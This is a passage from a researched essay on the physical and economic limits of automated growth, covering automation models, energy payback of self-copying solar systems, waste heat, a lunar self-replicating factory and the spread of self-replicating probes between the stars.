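Because of that difference, most of the arithmetic favours Binder. If all the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would get 20 times the labour. Under Jones and Tonetti's own equations, output would then rise about 72-fold (20 × 3.6). Binder's figure is smaller because he assumes fixed recipes, in which extra output from the automated tasks can't make up for the others at all. The main dispute is whether the workers could do the remaining jobs and how soon machines would learn them.

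Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up slowly. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, their simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, simulated growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raises the 2040 figure to 13 percent, a rate at which income would double in under six years. Jones warns that adoption can be slow, citing self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

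The historical data behind these simulations are less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that figure drops to 0.1 if the tool overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the framework but rejects the dates. It expects robots with general human-level skills around 2030, after which the weak links would be things like energy, and it forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, the value of σ hardly matters once people aren't the bottleneck. The robotics forecast rests mainly on the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, which may not carry over to physical work such as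 plumbing.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how the links could disappear. Production generates data, data lets machines take over more tasks, and new machines raise production. In this model, either data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output unbounded in finite time, even if machines and people complement each other at any given moment. Working robots would produce the kind of data that robots now lack. The result depends on data eventually being able to automate the tasks that are hardest to automate, which is much of what Jones and Tonetti question.

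The two camps also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only rewiring matters much to an economy that makes factories. GDP includes the others too, so it could grow slowly while steel, electricity and robots double every year. This is why Binder counts physical output. Slow automation of childcare doesn't undermine his argument, but the argument would be weaker if electricians were hard to replace.

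### Choosing to grow more slowly

People might not want so much production. A reader of Binder's first post asked who would buy a new car every other day. Demand should hold up for a while, though, because Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Beyond that, growth depends on whether the factories' owners want more of something, such as weapons, or choose to stop expanding.

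Governments could also ban the build-out, but Binder thinks regulation would slow it rather than prevent it, because the gains from allowing it would be enormous and the automated economy could be almost anywhere. If a state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals. Even if America and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

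The arithmetic supports him. A country with 1 percent of world output, growing at 0.6 a year while everyone else grew at 0.03, would match the rest of the world combined after about eight years, plus the time taken by the slow start. But a small country doesn't make its own machine tools, and nearly all the most advanced chips come from TSMC. A few governments acting together could withhold the equipment a latecomer needs. The American government showed it can move quickly when it put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

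The slow start also weakens the pressure to race. Binder writes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In the toy model, with 13 percent of GDP invested, a country two years ahead has only 17 percent more output when its rival begins, and about 47 percent more two years later. Governments would therefore lose fairly little output by holding back for the first few years. Military planners would have more reason to worry, because machinery and metals, which arms factories need most, are the industries that double first.

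## Limits of energy, materials and heat on Earth and around the Sun

An automated economy can't double faster than its power plants can generate the energy used to build them. The available energy, materials and cooling also limit its size. These limits still allow fast growth and a much larger economy. A power supply designed for fast reproduction might double every few weeks, while estimates of the doubling time for the whole economy with present-day methods are about a year. The world's power use could double about eight times before solar panels covered all the land on Earth.

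### How fast a power supply can copy itself

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all its output went into building more panels, it would add a tenth of a panel per day. In general,

g ≤ 1/(energy payback time)

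If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy needed to make another, the number of panels can't double in less than about seven days, even if labour and factories cost nothing. An economy that runs on those panels can't keep growing faster than the number of panels does.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, so growth powered by them would take at least eight months per doubling. One reader raised this objection when Forethought published its estimates of how fast robots could multiply. Another replied that no physical law makes a year the minimum, since duckweed, a floating plant that grows its own light-collecting surface, can double in a day or two.

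Binder finds the same obstacle using American industrial statistics. With robots doing the work, plants running at emergency rates and no offices or canteens to build, the economy he models can grow exponentially at a rate of 1.15 per year, doubling every seven months. That economy burns oil and gas. If it has to run on electricity from present-day solar farms, the rate drops to 0.48 and doubling takes 17 months.

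In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a solar power system for quick reproduction. Most of an ordinary panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel only needs to last a year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and resembles the sheeting farmers lay over their fields. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. At a sunny site it would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Batteries that store energy by turning rust into iron would supply power at night.

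The next table gives the payback time of the whole system when the power travels 1,000 kilometres. The last column shows the payback time if every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

| Part of the system | Days of output to repay it, with today's processes | Days at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 | 2.3 |
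| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.4 | 3.4 |

Most of the energy goes into moving the power, so the payback time depends mainly on distance. It is under two days if the factories stand next to the panels and run only while the sun shines, and four weeks if the power has to travel 3,000 kilometres. Better chemistry would help less, because the best steel and aluminium works already use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that.

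The factories that make the panels and power lines take energy to build too. An aluminium smelting pot in Binder's design takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62. The pot has to run for about 16 days before the energy going into its metal matches the energy that went into the pot itself. In an economy that grows slowly, the cost of the pot hardly matters. But if the number of pots has to double every two weeks, building them takes a large share of all energy. Adding up 36 processes of this kind, Binder gets

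payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth is the rate at which g times the payback time equals 1:

10.4g + 154g² = 1

This gives a growth rate g of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. It stays between about ten days and a month across four versions of the system, with or without batteries and long power lines, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit between steps. If the factories were as heavy as today's, the 13-day doubling time would rise to 32 days.

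Several parts of this design exist only in the laboratory or on paper. No company makes double-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and the film would have to survive a year of weather under thin plastic. The battery's main catalyst would need to last a year, but laboratories have run it for only hundreds of hours. An older catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent. Binder had Claude estimate the weight and construction time of the factories. The boldest of these estimates is for the delivery trucks, which would need about a nineteenth as much equipment per unit of freight as American trucking does now.

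Even if the whole calculation were correct, it would show only that energy doesn't prevent an economy from doubling within weeks. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains. Of these, chips matter most for a population of AI agents.

### What living things show

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. Forethought looks at animals with brains, because machines that rebuild an economy would have to respond to their surroundings. In good conditions, rat populations double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in about a day. The fruit fly figure is based on a fly taking seven days to grow from egg to adult and a female laying up to 100 eggs a day,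 so two flies could become 202 in eight days if every egg survived.

These examples prove that physics allows a complicated object, with a digestive system, limbs and a brain, to copy itself within days, but not that machines able to build everything in an economy could do the same. Fruit flies eat food that plants and yeast have already made. Plants and algae collect their own energy, but they take carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, while industry has to crush rock, about 200 tonnes of it for each tonne of copper. Binder also notes that the fastest algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

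Fruit flies are also inflexible. Forethought notes that nobody can program one to follow arbitrary instructions, as they can a computer chip. One reader suggested breeding huge numbers of fly-sized creatures and merging them into large robots, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. But metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and no known species uses it to combine thousands of animals into a larger one.

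The same readers disagreed about whether biology shows the fastest possible rate of replication or only a rate that machines could exceed. Forethought treats days or weeks as a bound on how fast the number of robots could eventually double. A critic replied that evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible design, and that nobody would take a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle. Machines might replicate faster than animals, as the critic argues, but vehicles got faster than cheetahs by specialising, and a machine that specialises in copying itself is of little use unless it can also make other things.

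### Learning while multiplying

Robots would probably get cheaper to make as their numbers grew, because manufacturers learn from experience. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while the world's installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has halved for roughly every 2.2 doublings of capacity. If robots cost half as much to make, existing robots can make new ones twice as fast, which doubles the growth rate. Forethought collected figures for comparable industries and concluded that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the cost halved.

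Forethought then estimated how many times the robot population could double. By its count in 2025, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each robot used about 100 watts, as a human body does, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion of them. Growing from 100,000 to 100 trillion is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

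| Doublings needed to halve the cost of a robot | Time for all 30 doublings | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 30 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 10 years | 6 days |
| 3 | 6 years | 9 hours |
| 1 | 2 years | less than a tenth of a second |

The last row is absurd, so the learning curve must flatten somewhere. But a limit on the final speed would make little difference to the total time. If the doubling time can't fall below 16 days, Binder's figure for the solar system, the robots in the row with three doublings per halving need about six and a half years instead of six. The first three doublings alone take three years, so the initial doubling time matters more than the final limit for forecasting when robots will be everywhere.

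The learning rates are uncertain. The fastest in the collection is Moore's law, where costs halve with every 0.2 doublings, but that figure is based on research spending rather than the number of chips made. A reader objected that chip costs fall 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubles, so halving them would take two to three doublings, much like in other industries.

Superintelligent AI might learn faster than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much from each robot, the industry would be as far along as if it had already built ten times as many, a head start of about three doublings. Later improvements would follow the same curve as before. A supplier that improves slowly could also hold back the rest. Forethought acknowledges that robot production won't keep speeding up if some essential type of factory or machine doesn't get cheaper and nothing can replace it.

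### How many doublings Earth has room for

People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts. At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels covering all 149 million square kilometres of land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts:

log₂(6,000/18) = 8.4 doublings

An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in less than nine years, and one that doubled every 16 days would reach it in four and a half months. The limit is generous, because it assumes that Antarctica is as sunny as a good solar site and that people would give up every farm and forest. But using only half the land would bring the limit only one doubling closer.

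*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans could supply a 100-fold increase in world energy use. This estimate counts all the sunlight, at 500 watts per square metre. With Binder's panels, the same increase would take 12 percent of the oceans, or 30 percent of the land.

The number of AI agents could double more times than total power use, because data centres start with a tiny share of it. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. On Epoch AI's median estimate, it does the work of 15 people, so one human-equivalent uses slightly less than 100 watts. If all 6,000 terawatts ran such chips, they would do the work of about 60 trillion people. Growing to that level from the 110 million human-equivalents that the world's chips could support in January 2026 would take 19 doublings, or about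 14 years at the current pace of one every nine months.

Some materials would run short well before the panels covered the land. Binder compares the amounts his system would need with the world's reserves, meaning deposits that companies can mine profitably today. The next table converts his figures into the power level at which each reserve would run out.

| Material | Main use in the system | Reserves last until | Doublings from today |
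|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layers | 60 terawatts | 1.7 |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | 70 terawatts | 2.0 |
| Tin | Thin layers in the panels | 480 terawatts | 4.7 |
| Nickel | Batteries | 540 terawatts | 4.9 |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 terawatts | 5.9 |
| Lead | Light-absorbing layers | 1,600 terawatts | 6.5 |
| Iron | Pylons and batteries | 3,200 terawatts | 7.5 |

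These figures leave out the rest of the economy's needs, so shortages would come earlier. Most of these shortages look solvable. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and engineers could probably design panels without caesium.

Copper is harder to replace. Binder's figures imply that all the copper geologists have identified would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered between a quarter and a third of the land, although he expects copper to become a constraint only once they cover most of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate of undiscovered deposits and puts the total at about 6.6 billion tonnes, somewhat more than the 5.3 billion tonnes that Binder's system would need to cover all land. An ordinary solar plant uses much more copper per unit of power than Binder's system.

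Exhausting those deposits would slow growth without stopping it, because ordinary rock still holds a vast amount of copper, at about 60 parts per million. Extracting a tonne would mean processing about 17,000 tonnes of rock instead of 200. If the energy needed rose in proportion, the payback time of Binder's system would go from 10 days to about 40. Engineers would presumably switch to aluminium for many cables before mining ordinary rock.

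Forethought argues more broadly from history that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. A reader replied that for most of history, people lived at the limit of what the land could feed. Each is right about a different period, because farmers had few substitutes for land, whereas industry has many for materials such as tin. A solar-powered economy's closest equivalent to farmland is space for panels, and it would reach that limit after only a few doublings.

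### Waste heat

Nuclear fusion could supply more power than sunlight on land, but heat would still limit how much power people could use on Earth, and better engineering can't remove that limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace or a computer. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much hotter. The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to lose:

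warming = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C. Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the planet's surface. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share of it that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The factor of 4 arises because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the sunlight.

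Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. The formula gives the following results for power sources that add new heat, such as nuclear plants or fossil fuels.

| Heat released | Doublings from today | Warming from heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 1,000 terawatts | 5.8 | 0.6 °C |
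| 6,000 terawatts | 8.4 | 3.5 °C |
| 20,000 terawatts | 10.1 | 11 °C |
| 100,000 terawatts | 12.4 | 47 °C |
| 220,000 terawatts | 13.6 | 85 °C |

In the last row, the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls this the "Kelvin Limit". Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 percent a year. That is about 14 doublings, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would get there in about 14 years.

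The planet would probably warm more than the formula predicts, because the formula holds the atmosphere constant, while in reality warmer air carries more water vapour, which traps heat. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

Blocking sunlight would make room for more waste heat, but Earth sheds only about 120,000 terawatts of heat at its present temperature and with its present atmosphere. Even if people blocked all sunlight, they could use no more than that, which is fewer than 13 doublings of today's energy use.

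Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. But panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected into space. Suppose a site receives 200 watts per square metre, the ground reflects 30 percent of it and the panel reflects 10 percent. The panel then absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, about as much as the electricity it delivers. Over dark forest or ocean, the extra heat would be close to zero. A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so solar panels add less heat even on ground as reflective as in this example.

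If chips became 1,000 times more efficient, the population could double ten more times without producing more heat. After that, more copies would again mean more heat. To grow much further, an economy would have to release its heat somewhere other than Earth.

### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), based on a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, describes a factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil, run on sunlight and build copies of itself.

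The team first had to deal with an old objection, that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, and this description would seem to need a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann had already solved this problem. His imaginary machine follows instructions on a tape to build a second machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. Living cells do something similar with DNA.

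The factory begins as a 100-ton seed. Mining robots collect lunar soil, and paving robots use focused sunlight to melt some of it into floor slabs. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful elements, a workshop turns them into parts, and other robots assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells supplies 1.7 megawatts. The factory takes a year to unpack and is then 120 metres across. After that, it makes 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

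The mass and the replication time were both assumptions, not results of an engineering calculation. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and it described the one-year replication time as a "strawman", a trial value for others to criticise. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), whose co-author Robert Freitas co-edited the original report, also describes both figures as assumptions.

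In the study's growth table, each working year equals two calendar years, presumably because any one place on the Moon gets sunlight only half the time. The table also compares two ways of organising the work.

| Calendar years | Working years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if all build together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 20 | 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
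| 36 | 18 | 131,072 | 37 million |

When all the factories work on the same copy, they finish it sooner, and it can then help build the next one. Two factories finish a third in half a year, and three finish a fourth in a third of a year. The population then grows about 2.7-fold per working year instead of twofold, because growth compounds within the year. The team wrote that output could reach about a million tons a year in "just 10 years", but that assumes full cooperation and counts only working years, so it would take 20 calendar years.

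Building this factory would be much harder than calculating its growth, because it has to make every one of its parts. Earlier studies estimated that a space factory could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed and import the rest, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts". Those imports would have to grow as fast as the number of factories. For example, 1,000 factories that each made 100 tons a year and imported 5 percent would need 5,000 tons of deliveries a year, or about 200 Apollo landings.

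NASA's team therefore aimed for a factory that could make everything, but found that the last few percent of the materials would take the most lunar soil to obtain. Getting 90 percent of the needed materials would take 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 for one that used all 84 elements found in American industry.

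Chips would be the hardest parts to make on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle report that the plan included a chip plant of just 7 tons, which would have made chips for a 1980s computer system. A plant for modern AI processors would need machines that only a few firms on Earth can build, so a lunar population of AI agents would probably depend on imported chips for a long time.

*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, proposes landing 10 tonnes and letting the factory grow to 100 before it makes copies. That would cut the launch mass by 90 percent but add a little over three doublings. But the 1980 team found that some equipment in its 100-ton design was already close to the smallest size that works. For example, the smallest useful plant for the main chemical process weighed about a ton, and the design needed two. A 10-tonne seed would therefore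 need different chemistry or more imports at first.

Factories would eventually run out of room on the Moon as well. A factory that only adds to its own edge can't grow exponentially for long, because the area behind the edge increases faster than the edge does. To keep growing exponentially, it has to ship copies to empty ground. About three billion of these factories would cover the Moon's surface, and reaching that number from a single factory takes between 31 and 32 doublings. Together they would generate about 5,000 terawatts, slightly less than solar panels covering all of Earth's land would.

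### The rest of the Sun's light

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the number of doublings between that and today's power use is

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.8 × 10¹³) = 44

Panels that turned a quarter of the light into electricity would reach their limit two doublings earlier. So about 8 doublings would fill Earth's land, and about 34 to 36 more would use all the Sun's light. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four decades.

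The Moon has enough mass to supply a film covering a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. The sphere would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, and covering it with film as light as Binder's would take about 2.8 × 10²² kilograms, or two-fifths of the Moon's mass. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes about 3 megajoules and making a kilogram of the film takes about 40, so lifting would be a small part of the energy needed. However, Binder's film is mostly plastic, and lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so builders would need other materials. The film would also have to survive radiation that it isn't exposed to on the ground. The mass estimate leaves out the machines that would use the power.

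Energy payback would matter less in space than on Earth. A panel that always faces the Sun at Earth's distance receives about seven times as much light as one at a good site on the ground, and needs no batteries for the night. Transport would probably become the slowest step. If every round of growth had to wait half a year for shipments, an economy that could otherwise double every 16 days would double about every two and a half months. The 36 doublings beyond Earth would then take about eight years instead of a year and a half. Growth could stay faster if each site made nearly everything it needed from local material, but then parts that only a few factories can make would again be a problem.

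## Expansion between the stars

An economy that already used all of the Sun's light could keep doubling only by reaching other stars, and the nearest is about 4.2 light years away. Settlement could spread no faster than the fastest ships, which cannot exceed the speed of light. However quickly machines copied themselves, the number of stars they could use would grow no faster than the volume of a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of those ships.

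### From doubling to cubic growth

A sphere's volume rises with the cube of its radius, and the radius rises in proportion to the time since the first ships left. After t years,

population ≤ constant × t³

The population doubles each time t grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The next doubling therefore takes about 0.26 times as long as the expansion has lasted so far. After 100 years of expansion it takes about 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes about 2,600.

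The speed of light prevents the number of settled stars from doubling every year for long. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a figure of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Starting from one settled star, yearly doubling would reach them all in 38 years. About 100 stars lie within 20 light years of the Sun, and at that density, light leaving the Sun would pass only about 700 stars in 38 years. It would take some 75,000 years to reach the far edge of the galaxy.

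The switch from exponential to cubic growth comes early. Suppose settlers fill each system before they move on. For the population to grow at a rate g, the settled volume has to grow at g too, so the radius R has to grow at g/3. The frontier then moves at gR/3, which reaches the ships' speed u when

R = 3u/g

With yearly doubling (g = 0.69) and ships that travel at the speed of light, R is 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. At a tenth of light speed, it is less than half a light year. Even slow growth soon reaches the limit. *Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978) cites a calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner for growth of 2 percent a year with a frontier moving at light speed. In his calculation, every habitable planet out to about 160 light years is as crowded as Earth within 500 years, and growth has to slow down. The formula gives 150 light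 years for the same growth rate and speed.

From then on the growth rate can't exceed 3/t, which is 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003 percent after a million. The limit drops further once the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick, because the settled region can spread only sideways. The population then grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes 0.41 times the time already elapsed.

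Settlers might use the comets that surround the Sun far beyond the planets. Moore (2011) imagines five trillion comets with a 20-gigawatt colony on each. Together the colonies would use 10²³ watts, less than a thousandth of the Sun's output, so the comets would be more useful as stepping stones to other stars than as room for growth.

### How stops slow the frontier

A ship that reaches a new star can't launch another straight away. If neighbouring settlements are D light years apart, ships travel at a fraction u of light speed, and each settlement needs T years before it launches, then the frontier covers D light years every D/u + T years:

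frontier speed = D/(D/u + T)

If AI agents travel in hops of 10 light years at a tenth of light speed and spend 500 years at each stop, they expand at an average of 10/(100 + 500), or about 1.7 percent, of light speed.

| Hop | Ship speed | Stop | Frontier speed | Time to cross 75,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10% of light speed | none | 10% | 750,000 years |
| 10 light years | 10% | 500 years | 1.7% | 4.5 million years |
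| 10 light years | 50% | 500 years | 1.9% | 3.9 million years |
| 10 light years | 10% | 5,000 years | 0.2% | 38 million years |
| 100 light years | 10% | 500 years | 6.7% | 1.1 million years |

Ships that are five times faster barely help if the stops are long, whereas longer hops help a lot.

In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, whose colonies would then send out their own. He calculated that in the fastest case, with no pause between trips, the frontier would move at a tenth of light speed and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Allowing colonies some time to establish themselves raises this to two million years, according to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*. If each hop is 20 light years, that corresponds to a stop of about 400 years at each colony.

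Newman and Sagan thought Hart had confused the speed of ships with the speed of the frontier. They pointed out that the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, Iberians reached America, and the United States explored the solar system. Each colony took centuries or millennia to be able to launch its own ventures, and by then its parent had declined.

For machines, T depends on how fast a small factory grows into one that can build starships. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a ship of 10.7 million tons, 94 percent of it fusion fuel, that cruises at 12 percent of light speed. On arrival, it lands a 443-ton "seed" on a small moon of a planet like Jupiter. Over 500 years the seed builds a 346,000-ton complex of mines, refineries and robots, while balloon factories extract fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The complex then needs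 another 500 years to build and fuel one copy of the ship.

The seed would need 390,000 years to build a ship directly. Building the complex first is faster because the machinery multiplies 780-fold before it builds the ship. That growth takes 500 years, or one doubling every 52 years, which is far slower than the yearly doublings that Binder calculates for an automated economy on Earth. Freitas assumed technology about ten times better than that of 1980.

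With hops of 10 light years and 1,000 years at each stop before the first launch, his probes would advance at 0.9 percent of light speed and cross the galaxy in about eight million years, though his own estimate was around ten million. If growth at each stop took decades instead, travel would take most of the time, and the frontier could move almost as fast as the ships.

Self-copying probes aren't always the best choice. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) compares them with ordinary probes that a home world builds at a rate of one every ten years. Simple probes that visit one star each return information faster for searches of up to about 1,000 stars within 100 light years. Self-copying probes are clearly better only in programmes that last more than 10,000 years and cover more than a million stars. Their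 advantage takes a long time to appear because each generation lasts a thousand years.

### Probes that fill the galaxy

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler used this idea to argue that no alien species capable of sending such probes exists. He assumed a species with rockets like ours and a self-copying machine about as intelligent as a person. Its probes would fill the galaxy within 300 million years, which requires an average speed of only about 75 kilometres a second. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts his argument that cost would be no obstacle, because the species would pay only for the first few probes and the rest would build themselves from local materials. Tipler based his conclusion on the absence of such probes here.

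Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no sensible species would build self-replicating probes. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) summarises their calculation that, with unchecked exponential growth, a single probe could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years.

That figure depends more on how fast the probes spread than on how fast they copy themselves. Growing from Freitas's 443-ton seed to the mass of all the galaxy's stars, roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms, takes about 120 doublings, so two million years allows 17,000 years for each. But the frontier would have to advance at an average of nearly 4 percent of light speed. Ships travelling at a tenth of light speed in 10-light-year hops could therefore stop for no more than about 170 years between hops. Nearly all the mass is also inside stars, where probes couldn't easily mine it. The danger to planets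 and asteroids doesn't depend on these details.

The dispute is mostly about whether engineers could prevent a harmful mutation. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, defends Tipler's answer that designers can build in checks that stop a faulty copy from ever working. He compares about 100 billion copying events, one for each star, with the 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime. From that ratio, he puts the risk of a cancer-like runaway across the galaxy at about a 100,000th of one person's risk of cancer, and many people never get cancer.

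This undercounts the copying, because a settled system would make many machines and run many copies of their software. At 100,000 copies per system, the two totals would be equal. Wiley's stronger argument is that computers can check a copied file exactly. Deliberate changes are harder to guard against, because a machine can learn, or redesign its successors to suit a new environment, without making any copying error.

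Wiley also describes an argument by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand that some mutated probes would stop exploring and prey on others, which would stall the expansion. He answers that these predators couldn't overtake the frontier, because their prey always move outward at full speed and the predators also have to stop and reproduce. They could still destroy what lies behind the frontier, leaving an expanding shell of probes around a ruined interior.

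Newman and Sagan got much slower expansion by treating settlers as a diffusing population. Their model is based partly on the study of animal dispersal. They explain it with a drunkard who staggers between lampposts, equally likely to go left or right each time. After 100 moves, he is typically only about ten lampposts from where he began. If emigrants choose destinations this way, most of their journeys don't extend the frontier. The model also limits each planet's population to a carrying capacity.

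They then asked how long the nearest other civilisation would have to last for its frontier to reach Earth. It would need 30 million years if newly settled planets fill up by local growth, and 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe, if the population doesn't grow at all. The result is not very sensitive to the inputs. In models of this type the frontier's speed rises with the square root of the growth rate, so if the population grows 100 times faster, the frontier moves only ten times faster.

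The model fits people who emigrate when they feel like it much better than it fits a fleet instructed to fly outward. In a simulation by Eric Jones, settlers leave because their planets are full, and the frontier rarely advances at less than a tenth of the ships' speed. At that rate, settlers whose ships travel at a tenth of light speed would cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Newman and Sagan object that societies which control their population wouldn't expand that way. Machines that copy themselves to explore might, even if their number in each system stayed small.

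The motion of stars also helps settlers with slow ships. Stars typically move at a few tens of kilometres a second relative to their neighbours, so a settled star drifts about 10 light years in 100,000 years and carries its inhabitants past new targets. In a model described in *SETI & Technosignatures* that includes this drift, settlers can readily fill the Milky Way even with conservative assumptions about ship speeds and launch rates.

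### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, propose a plan with almost no intermediate stops. One solar system launches probes directly at every galaxy it can reach. Each probe then builds a base and launches others at every star in its galaxy. Nearly every star is two or three rounds of copying from home, so the time to fill a region is mostly travel time.

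They begin with the payload, a self-copying machine they call a replicator, which has to land on an asteroid and build everything else there. They choose a mass of 30 grams by analogy with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. They take Freitas's seed, rounded up to 500 tons, as an upper bound.

The probe then needs to brake when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a rocket and ignore easier methods, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. The rocket's launch mass m₀ follows from

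change in speed = c × tanh(w × ln(m₀/m₁))

Here c is the speed of light, m₁ is the mass left at the end, and w is the fuel's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. With w at 0.084, the value assumed for nuclear fusion, stopping 30 grams from 80 percent of light speed takes a 15-ton rocket.

To power the launches, machines would take Mercury apart and turn half of it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Electromagnetic guns would then fire the probes, converting half of the electricity into kinetic energy. The next table shows how long the launches would take if they used the swarm's entire output.

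| Rocket for braking | Cruising speed | Probe mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

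The universe's expansion is speeding up and carries distant galaxies out of reach, even for light, so the number of reachable galaxies is finite and cubic growth ends too. If each of the 4.1 billion reachable galaxies had as many stars as the Milky Way, they would contain about 10²¹ stars, or 70 doublings from a single star.

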